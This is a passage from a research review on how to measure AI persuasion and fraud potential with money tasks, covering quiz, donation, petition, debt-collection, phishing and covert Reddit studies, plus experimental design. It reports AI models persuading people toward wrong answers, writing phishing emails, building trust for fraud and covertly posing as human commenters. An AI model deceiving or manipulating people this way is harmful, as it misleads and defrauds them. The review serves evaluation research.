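Claude was the better persuader for both right and wrong answers, which is some evidence of a general skill. Its lead looks larger for wrong answers, but people working alone got about 30% of answers wrong, so there was more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. Compared with people working alone, Claude reduced the number of errors by about 41% when it argued for the right answer, and reduced the number of correct answers by about 22% when it argued for the wrong one.

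A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not match this pattern. It was significantly better than the humans at getting people to accept wrong answers, but not right ones. This evidence is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a human persuader. If DeepSeek's advantage with wrong answers is real, a charity task with strict honesty rules could underrate a model that is unusually good at lying.

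The quiz resembles some kinds of fraud, such as false investment tips, more closely than a donation does, because the target wants to make money and loses it by trusting bad advice. The persuader needs to seem reliable but doesn't need the target to be generous.

People also trusted Claude less as the questions went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose the answer it argued for, and lost about one point of that lead with each question. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed its advice less afterwards. A money task with one conversation and one decision can't detect this loss of trust, but it would be a problem for a fraudster who needs several payments.

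Spotting lies may be harder when nobody can check the answer. In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

### An experiment with many models and several outcomes

The main results so far measure different things against different comparison groups:

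| Study | Comparison | Money outcome | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI and canvassers | Donations: AI ahead by 14.7 points of the bonus | Attitudes: AI ahead by 5.9 points |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | AI and neutral chat | Donations: +4.9 points of the bonus | Signing: +12.8 and +19.7 points |
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | AI and cards | Donating: odds ratio 1.25 | Signing: odds ratio 1.25 to 1.34 |
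| Same study, finance | AI and cards | Staking bonus: odds ratio 1.38 to 1.52 | Seeing an adviser: odds ratio 1.16 to 1.20 |
| Same study, health | AI and cards | Paying for a trial: odds ratio 1.02 to 1.16 | Seeing an adviser: odds ratio 1.05 to 1.07 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Persuasive chatbot and search page | Keeping the book over $1: +4.6 points, not significant | Choosing a sponsored book: +38.8 points |
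| Liu and colleagues | Claude and paid humans | Correct (paid) answers: 4.4 points higher with honest advice, 7.3 lower with deceptive advice | – |

None of these studies ranks a large number of models by the money they raise and then ranks the same models on something else. An experiment that did so could use 20 models and three outcomes: a donation, a signature and a change of opinion. Each participant would have three chats on different days, each with a different model and about a different cause. The researchers would measure only one outcome after each chat, so that signing a petition couldn't influence a donation, and would instruct the model to pursue that outcome. All three rankings would then come from the same pool of people.

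About 12,000 participants would give each model 600 chats for each outcome. Suppose that the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points on both donations and signatures. Gifts have a standard deviation of about 35 points and signing of about 50, so the reliabilities would be 0.89 and 0.79. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.67, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. That is clearly different from zero, and the experiment would need fewer people than the two petition experiments had. (It would also need a control group with neutral chats.)

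If the researchers tested twenty of the newest models, the models might differ by much less than 4 points, and noise would again hide the correlation. Adding old and weak models would widen the spread, but the correlation might then show only that models that write badly do badly at everything. The researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the weak models, and record refusals separately.

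Evaluators should also report the results separately for people who supported each cause beforehand and people who didn't. Among supporters, donations might correlate with signatures, while neither correlates with changes of opinion. A money task would then be a good test of whether a model can get sympathetic people to act, but evaluators would need a different test for whether it can change the minds of everyone else.

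## Laboratory, online panel or field

People in the donation experiment had signed up for a study, and the researchers paid them for the time they spent chatting. Charities and fraudsters approach people who have not agreed to take part in anything and can walk away. Economists have argued for about twenty years over how well results from studies with recruited, paid participants predict behaviour in situations like these. They have also measured how many people avoid a request for money when they can.

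### Four kinds of experiment

*Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) lists six factors that determine how close an experiment is to ordinary life: the participants, the information they bring, the goods involved, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the setting. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) uses three questions to sort experiments into four types. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

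| Type | Participants from the population of interest? | Natural setting? | Do they know about the study? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | No | No | Yes | Survey workers divide a bonus |
| Artefactual field experiment | Yes | No | Yes | A charity's own donors divide a bonus |
| Framed field experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Donors join a study and then receive real appeals at home |
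| Natural field experiment | Yes | Yes | No | A charity randomises which appeal its donors receive |

Most of the AI trials are laboratory experiments by this scheme, even though no participant visited a laboratory. List treats a stylised task on Prolific or Mechanical Turk as a laboratory study with a different pool of volunteers. Matching the sample to the census helps only a little, because people who accept a paid study can differ from people of the same age and education who decline.

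In the donation experiment, the human persuaders were professional fundraisers working for a charity they knew, but the targets were survey participants. The petition experiments are closer to the field in that people signed real petitions with their own names, but the researchers still brought them to a paid audience. The human version of MakeMePay is further from the field, because the money was imaginary. List adds a fourth question for such cases, which is whether the payoff is real. He points out that a person who says she would give $50 enjoys feeling generous even if she pays nothing, so hypothetical questions should exaggerate giving most where generosity looks good.

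The same framework splits the gap between a laboratory result and a natural one into four parts:

laboratory effect − natural field effect = population gap + setting gap + awareness gap + participation gap

The participation gap arises because people choose whether to join a study. Those who expect to gain from it, or who have little else to do, are more likely to sign up. An artefactual field experiment removes the population gap, a framed one also removes the setting gap, and a natural one removes all four. Adding the gaps together is a simplification, because they can affect each other. For example, knowing that they are being studied may affect volunteers more than other people, and the size of the awareness gap would then depend on who is tested.

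List is well known for field experiments, but he argues that economists are abandoning the laboratory too readily. A laboratory can ensure that everyone receives the treatment and that the researcher sees every outcome. In the field, letters go unopened and people disappear from the data. The donation experiment had the laboratory's advantage. Only 3.5% of the participants matched with a partner left before deciding on a donation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the rate differed between groups.

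### Levitt and List against Camerer

The modern dispute began with Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* They describe a person who cares about both money and doing the right thing:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, W is its effect on the person's wealth, and M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort it brings them. The variable v is the size of the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm, and s is how closely other people are watching. Laboratories typically combine small stakes with close scrutiny, and both should make people more generous. Context and selection can also change behaviour.

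Their main example of scrutiny comes from List's work with sports card dealers. In a laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, as if repaying a kindness. List then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the study. When buyers couldn't check a card's quality and were unlikely to come back, dealers supplied hardly any extra quality in return for higher offers.

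Context is harder for a researcher to control, because participants bring some of it with them. The Orma, a people in Kenya, likened one laboratory game to the harambee, a local collection for projects such as schools, and gave generously. Similarly, one participant in an AI trial may treat the chat as a conversation with a street fundraiser, and another as a customer service window.

The evidence is mixed on whether volunteers are more generous than other participants. Dealers who turned down the laboratory study but appeared in the one at the card show were less generous there than dealers who had accepted, although there were too few of them to rule out chance. But Eckel and Grossman found that students they asked to take part during a class gave more than students who had volunteered.

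Levitt and List also accept that laboratories can understate generosity, since people may give more in front of their children or to somebody they know. More importantly for fraud, they add that businesses outside the laboratory can design a setting to exploit their customers' mistakes, as health clubs do when they sell memberships that people rarely use. Experimenters do not design dictator games to make the dictator lose as much as possible.

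The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments test general principles, so they should not be judged by how well they match one particular market. He added that students, small sums and close scrutiny are habits of laboratory work that researchers can change. He reviewed studies that had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a field setting and concluded that the results usually agreed. He also reanalysed the card dealers' data and thought the difference between the laboratory and the show was statistically weaker than it had seemed.

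Camerer's first argument is little help to people who evaluate AI systems, because they do want to know about particular settings, such as fraud against pensioners. His second is more useful. An AI trial can recruit older people, raise the bonus or hide individual gifts from the researchers while remaining an online panel experiment. But none of these changes lets people ignore the persuader altogether, and neither side made that freedom central to the dispute.

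### Whether laboratory giving predicts other giving

Several studies have followed the same people from one setting to the other. The University of Zurich asks students every semester whether they want to contribute to two funds for fellow students. Benz and Meier (2008) compared records of these contributions with what the same students gave to the funds in an experiment, and found correlations of roughly 0.3. The amounts, however, differed greatly. Levitt and List report that students who had never contributed before gave 60% of their endowment in the experiment, and that those who contributed nothing in the following two years had given more than half.

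Franzen and Pointner (2013) had people play a dictator game and later sent each of them what looked like a misdelivered letter with cash inside. The letters arrived about a month after the game in one study and two years after it in the other. In both, people who had given something in the game were more likely to send the letter on. Finding this link after two years is impressive, although returning lost money tests honesty as well as generosity.

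Winking and Mizer (2013) ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A stranger who claimed to be leaving town gave people casino chips while another person waited nearby. In one version, he suggested that they could share the chips. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any, while people who knew they were in an experiment behaved much more like laboratory participants. But the recipient was an unknown adult with no obvious need, so the result is weak evidence about giving to charities.

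Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) made the broadest comparison. They had people play several games and then, on their way out, face requests such as giving to a charity or helping to carry boxes. The games predicted this behaviour poorly. They also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between games and behaviour elsewhere.

Games can measure something real even when their correlation with good deeds is low, because a single deed also depends on circumstances. Whether someone helps to carry a box, for example, depends on her mood, whether her back hurts and when her train leaves. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) therefore had people play three games on seven occasions and record their good deeds for 14 days. Single games and single deeds were weakly related, but the relationship was much stronger when the researchers averaged over many of each.

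The arithmetic shows how much averaging can matter. If one measurement has reliability R, the average of k of them has reliability

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Suppose that one game has a reliability of 0.5, one good deed has a reliability of 0.1, and the true correlation between the underlying traits is 0.6. (These figures are invented.) The attenuation formula from the previous section gives:

| What the researcher compares | Reliability of games | Reliability of deeds | Correlation she sees |
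|---|---|---|---|
| One game and one deed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Seven games and 14 deeds | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

So a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a fairly strong link between laboratory generosity and everyday generosity.

All these studies test whether the same people are generous in both places, whereas a monetary transfer task measures which persuader raises more. A participant who gives 50p in a survey may give nothing on the street, but the same appeal may still raise more in both places. There is some reason to expect persuaders' scores to be more consistent than individuals' scores, because a persuader's score averages over hundreds of people, while a person's may depend on a single gift. But no published study seems to have ranked the same AI persuaders both in a paid survey and on people who hadn't signed up for one.

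### People who avoid the request

Some people give only because they can't easily leave. Levitt and List describe experiments that let people leave a dictator game. In one of them, so many left that Lazear, Malmendier and Weber concluded that most people who share would rather not have to.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested this on doorsteps near Chicago. Fundraisers visited some homes without warning. At others, the researchers hung a flyer on the door the day before, saying when the fundraiser would come. A third group received a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want a visit.

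The warning reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. The flyer without the box did not clearly reduce total giving, since some of the people who stayed away would have given nothing and other people may have made sure to be home. The flyer with the box cut giving by 28% to 42%, and most of the missing gifts were under $10. Small gifts therefore seem to come disproportionately from people who would have preferred not to be asked. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 when the charity was local and about $1.40 when it was far away. These amounts are estimates of D, the discomfort of refusing in the earlier model of a giver.

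Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied how shoppers avoided requests for donations at a supermarket with two main entrances. Salvation Army volunteers rang bells at one or both doors, and either kept quiet or said "please give". The spoken request raised giving by more than half. But when a volunteer was speaking at only one door, about a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went another way. Far fewer shoppers avoided the silent bell-ringers.

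Participants in the donation experiment could not easily avoid being asked to give. They could end the chat early, but the donation question still followed, and anyone who left the study altogether gave up their pay. The control group doesn't correct for this, because its members faced the same constraint.

Outside a survey, people can avoid an AI system, which could make it look more or less persuasive. Closing a chat window is easier than walking past a charity fundraiser ringing a bell, so more people may do it. But if a chatbot creates less pressure, people may have less reason to avoid it, and those who stay may be the ones who want to hear more.

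### Money raised per person approached

A simple formula combines the persuader's effect with people's freedom to avoid it:

money raised per person approached = chance of engaging × effect among those who engage

The table applies this to the donation experiment's estimates of 21.3p for the AI system and 6.6p for the canvassers, using invented engagement rates.

| Chance of engaging | AI system, per 1,000 people approached | Canvassers, per 1,000 people approached |
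|---|---|---|
| 100% (paid chat) | £213.00 | £66.00 |
| 30% | £63.90 | £19.80 |
| 10% | £21.30 | £6.60 |
| 3% | £6.39 | £1.98 |
| 1% | £2.13 | £0.66 |

The AI system raises more than the canvassers in every row, but their engagement rates may differ. If 10% of people stop for a canvasser and 3% reply to an AI system's message, the canvassers raise slightly more per person approached. The canvassers come out ahead whenever the AI system's engagement rate is less than 31% of theirs (6.6 ÷ 21.3). An AI system could still raise more in total by approaching far more people, since each extra message costs very little, but a charity may contact only so many people and doesn't want to annoy them.

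The formula has a catch. The effect among people who engage may not be 21.3p, which is an average over everyone in a paid study, including people who would never have replied. Suppose that 20% of participants would have replied to an unpaid message. Here are two ways in which their effect and everyone else's could average out at 21.3p:

| Who is easier to persuade | Effect on the 20% who would reply | Effect on the other 80% | Raised per person approached |
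|---|---|---|---|
| People who would reply | 40p | 16.6p | 8p |
| Everyone else | 5p | 25.4p | 1p |

The second row is plausible if the people who reply to charities would have given anyway. So the same paid survey result is compatible with outcomes that differ by up to a factor of eight, even when the engagement rate is known.

An appeal can also affect the people who avoid it. A regular donor who is tired of messages may cancel a gift that she would otherwise have made. The full formula is

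money raised per person approached = e × τ₁ + (1 − e) × τ₀

where e is the chance of engaging, τ₁ is the effect on people who engage and τ₀ is the effect on people who don't. If e is 10%, τ₁ is 21.3p and τ₀ is −3p, the charity loses about 0.6p for each person it approaches, even though every conversation works.

Researchers can measure the left side of this formula directly by randomising whom they approach and counting the gifts of everyone in both groups, whether or not they engaged. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. *Persuasion Through AI-Enhanced Communication* (Dube, 2025) applies it to the people who ask for money. The registered design has 360 people on Prolific play a dictator game in which the recipient cannot send a message, can write one, or can write one with an AI chatbot's help. Recipients who can write may choose not to, and the main analysis still counts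 those rounds. It therefore measures what access to the chatbot is worth to someone asking for money, which is less than the value of a good AI message if many people don't use it. The person who asks also keeps the money, unlike in the charity tasks.

Engagement may matter more than skill when messages go to very large audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Tappin (2025), who found that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. If one appeal raises three times as much per reader as another, but the weaker one reaches a hundred times as many readers, the weaker one raises about 33 times as much money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* supports a similar view with its own data. A campaign that used its worst strategy instead of its best would need only 46% more conversations to win the same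 number of signatures.

This is a good reason not to read a high score on a money task as a forecast of mass influence. But it depends on attention being scarce, and some AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If one of these chatbots began asking for money in the middle of an ordinary conversation, it would not first have to get the user's attention. Political campaigns in the United States also send billions of text messages each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold the conversation when a voter replies.

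### AI persuaders outside paid surveys

There is little direct evidence from the field, and not all of it favours AI. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi and colleagues studied telephone calls in which a real lender asked people who were late in repaying consumer loans for their own money. AI callers got substantially less repaid than human callers. Switching to a human after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less. The researchers suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

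The AI callers were older than today's frontier models, and a current system might do better. The result also comes from voice calls about debts, whereas the donation experiment used text to ask for gifts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an advantage in a paid chat will appear wherever money changes hands, because a borrower can hang up and the lender needs her to keep her word after the call ends.

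Research on scams has mostly used volunteers. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive but harmless emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked on a link:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control (ordinary junk email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI system clearly beat the junk email, but its tie with the human experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the AI system and the experts runs from roughly −28 to +28 percentage points. In a later test with 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked on links in AI-written emails, with an interval of about 6% to 18%. That test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have clicked on an ordinary scam.

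Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied fraud in which the scammer first builds a relationship. Volunteers exchanged messages with an AI system and with human operators for a week without knowing which was which, and each partner then made a harmless request. The AI system got 46% to comply, against 18% for the humans. The study was small, but it allowed time to build trust, which no ten-minute money task does. However, its participants had agreed to a week of conversation, while a real scammer loses most people at the first message.

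None of these scam trials measured money. A click is only an early step, and the later ones matter just as much:

expected loss per person approached = P(click) × P(pay, given a click) × average payment

If 11% of people click, 5% of those pay and the average payment is $500, the expected loss is $2.75 per person approached. If only 0.5% of those who click pay, the expected loss falls to about 28 cents. The volunteer trials provide an estimate of the click rate, but the payment rate has to be guessed.

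The best-known covert trial of an AI persuader tested whether it could change opinions. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than a thousand comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users didn't know they were arguing with AI or taking part in research. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. After the researchers revealed the study in 2025, the forum's moderators complained and the team decided not to publish.

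List defends research without consent if it meets three conditions from the Belmont Report, the founding statement of American research ethics. Hiding the study must be necessary, the risk to participants must be minimal, and researchers must have a plan for telling them afterwards where appropriate. He argues that natural field experiments routinely meet these conditions because they leave people's surroundings as they were. His argument is fair when a charity randomises which of two honest letters it sends, since the donors would have received a letter anyway. It doesn't fit a scam trial, where the researchers would be adding the scam. It is also doubtful for the Reddit study, because users who came to argue with people would not otherwise have met the study's accounts.

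No published field experiment seems to have tested whether a charity's supporters give more when asked by an AI system or by a human fundraiser. This is surprising, because charities could lawfully run one with honest appeals and real gifts.

### Which design suits which question

| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Ethical limits | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated target | Changes in a model's behaviour towards one fixed target | Very low | Few | The target is not a person |
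| Paid online panel | Effect of a conversation on people who stay for it | Low to moderate | Consent, small losses | Nobody can avoid the request |
| Panel of donors or likely fraud victims | The same effect in the group that matters | Moderate | Extra care with vulnerable people | Volunteers differ from those who decline |
| Consented trial in daily life | Responses amid ordinary distractions | Moderate to high | No real losses, full explanation afterwards | Volunteers may be on their guard |
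| Natural field experiment | Money raised per person approached, in one market | High, unless an organisation already sends appeals | Only honest requests that people might receive anyway | One organisation at one time, with missing data |

For ranking models, the paid panel is usually the right choice. Every model gets the same attention from similar people, so detecting differences in skill takes the fewest participants. But the panel can't detect a model that people would rather not talk to. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each model write an invitation to chat about the charity, paying participants the same whether or not they accept, and then offering everyone the chance to donate. Average gifts among everyone invited would then reflect both how well each model gets people to listen and how well it persuades them once they do.

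A field experiment is poorly suited to detecting small differences between models because most of the people approached never interact with the persuader. In the earlier example, a paid panel needed about 1,500 people to detect a 5p gap between two models. If only 1% of people in a field experiment reply, repliers give an average of 40p, and everyone else gives nothing, the difference per person approached falls to 0.05p and the study needs about 350,000 people. Large charities and technology companies can run experiments of that size, but few university researchers can.

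Measuring the harm from fraud takes several study designs, because no ethical experiment can measure all of it. Consented trials in daily life can estimate how many people respond to a first message and how many are still talking a week later. A panel of older people with real bonuses can show how much difference a persuader makes once someone is listening. Only banks and police have good data on the last step, how much people pay and whether they stop in time. Multiplying these figures compounds their errors, so the result should be a range, probably a wide one, since people who volunteer for a scam study may be more careful than those who fall for scams.

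A charity that wants to forecast its income should run a natural field experiment on its own supporters. It should randomise at the first contact, before anyone has chosen whether to reply, and count every gift and every cancelled regular donation for the next year. List warns that even a perfect result belongs to one place and time, so what a retailer learns from customers in Atlanta in 2026 may not hold in Phoenix in 2030. Results for an AI fundraiser could go out of date sooner, because supporters may reply to their first message from a chatbot out of curiosity and ignore the tenth.
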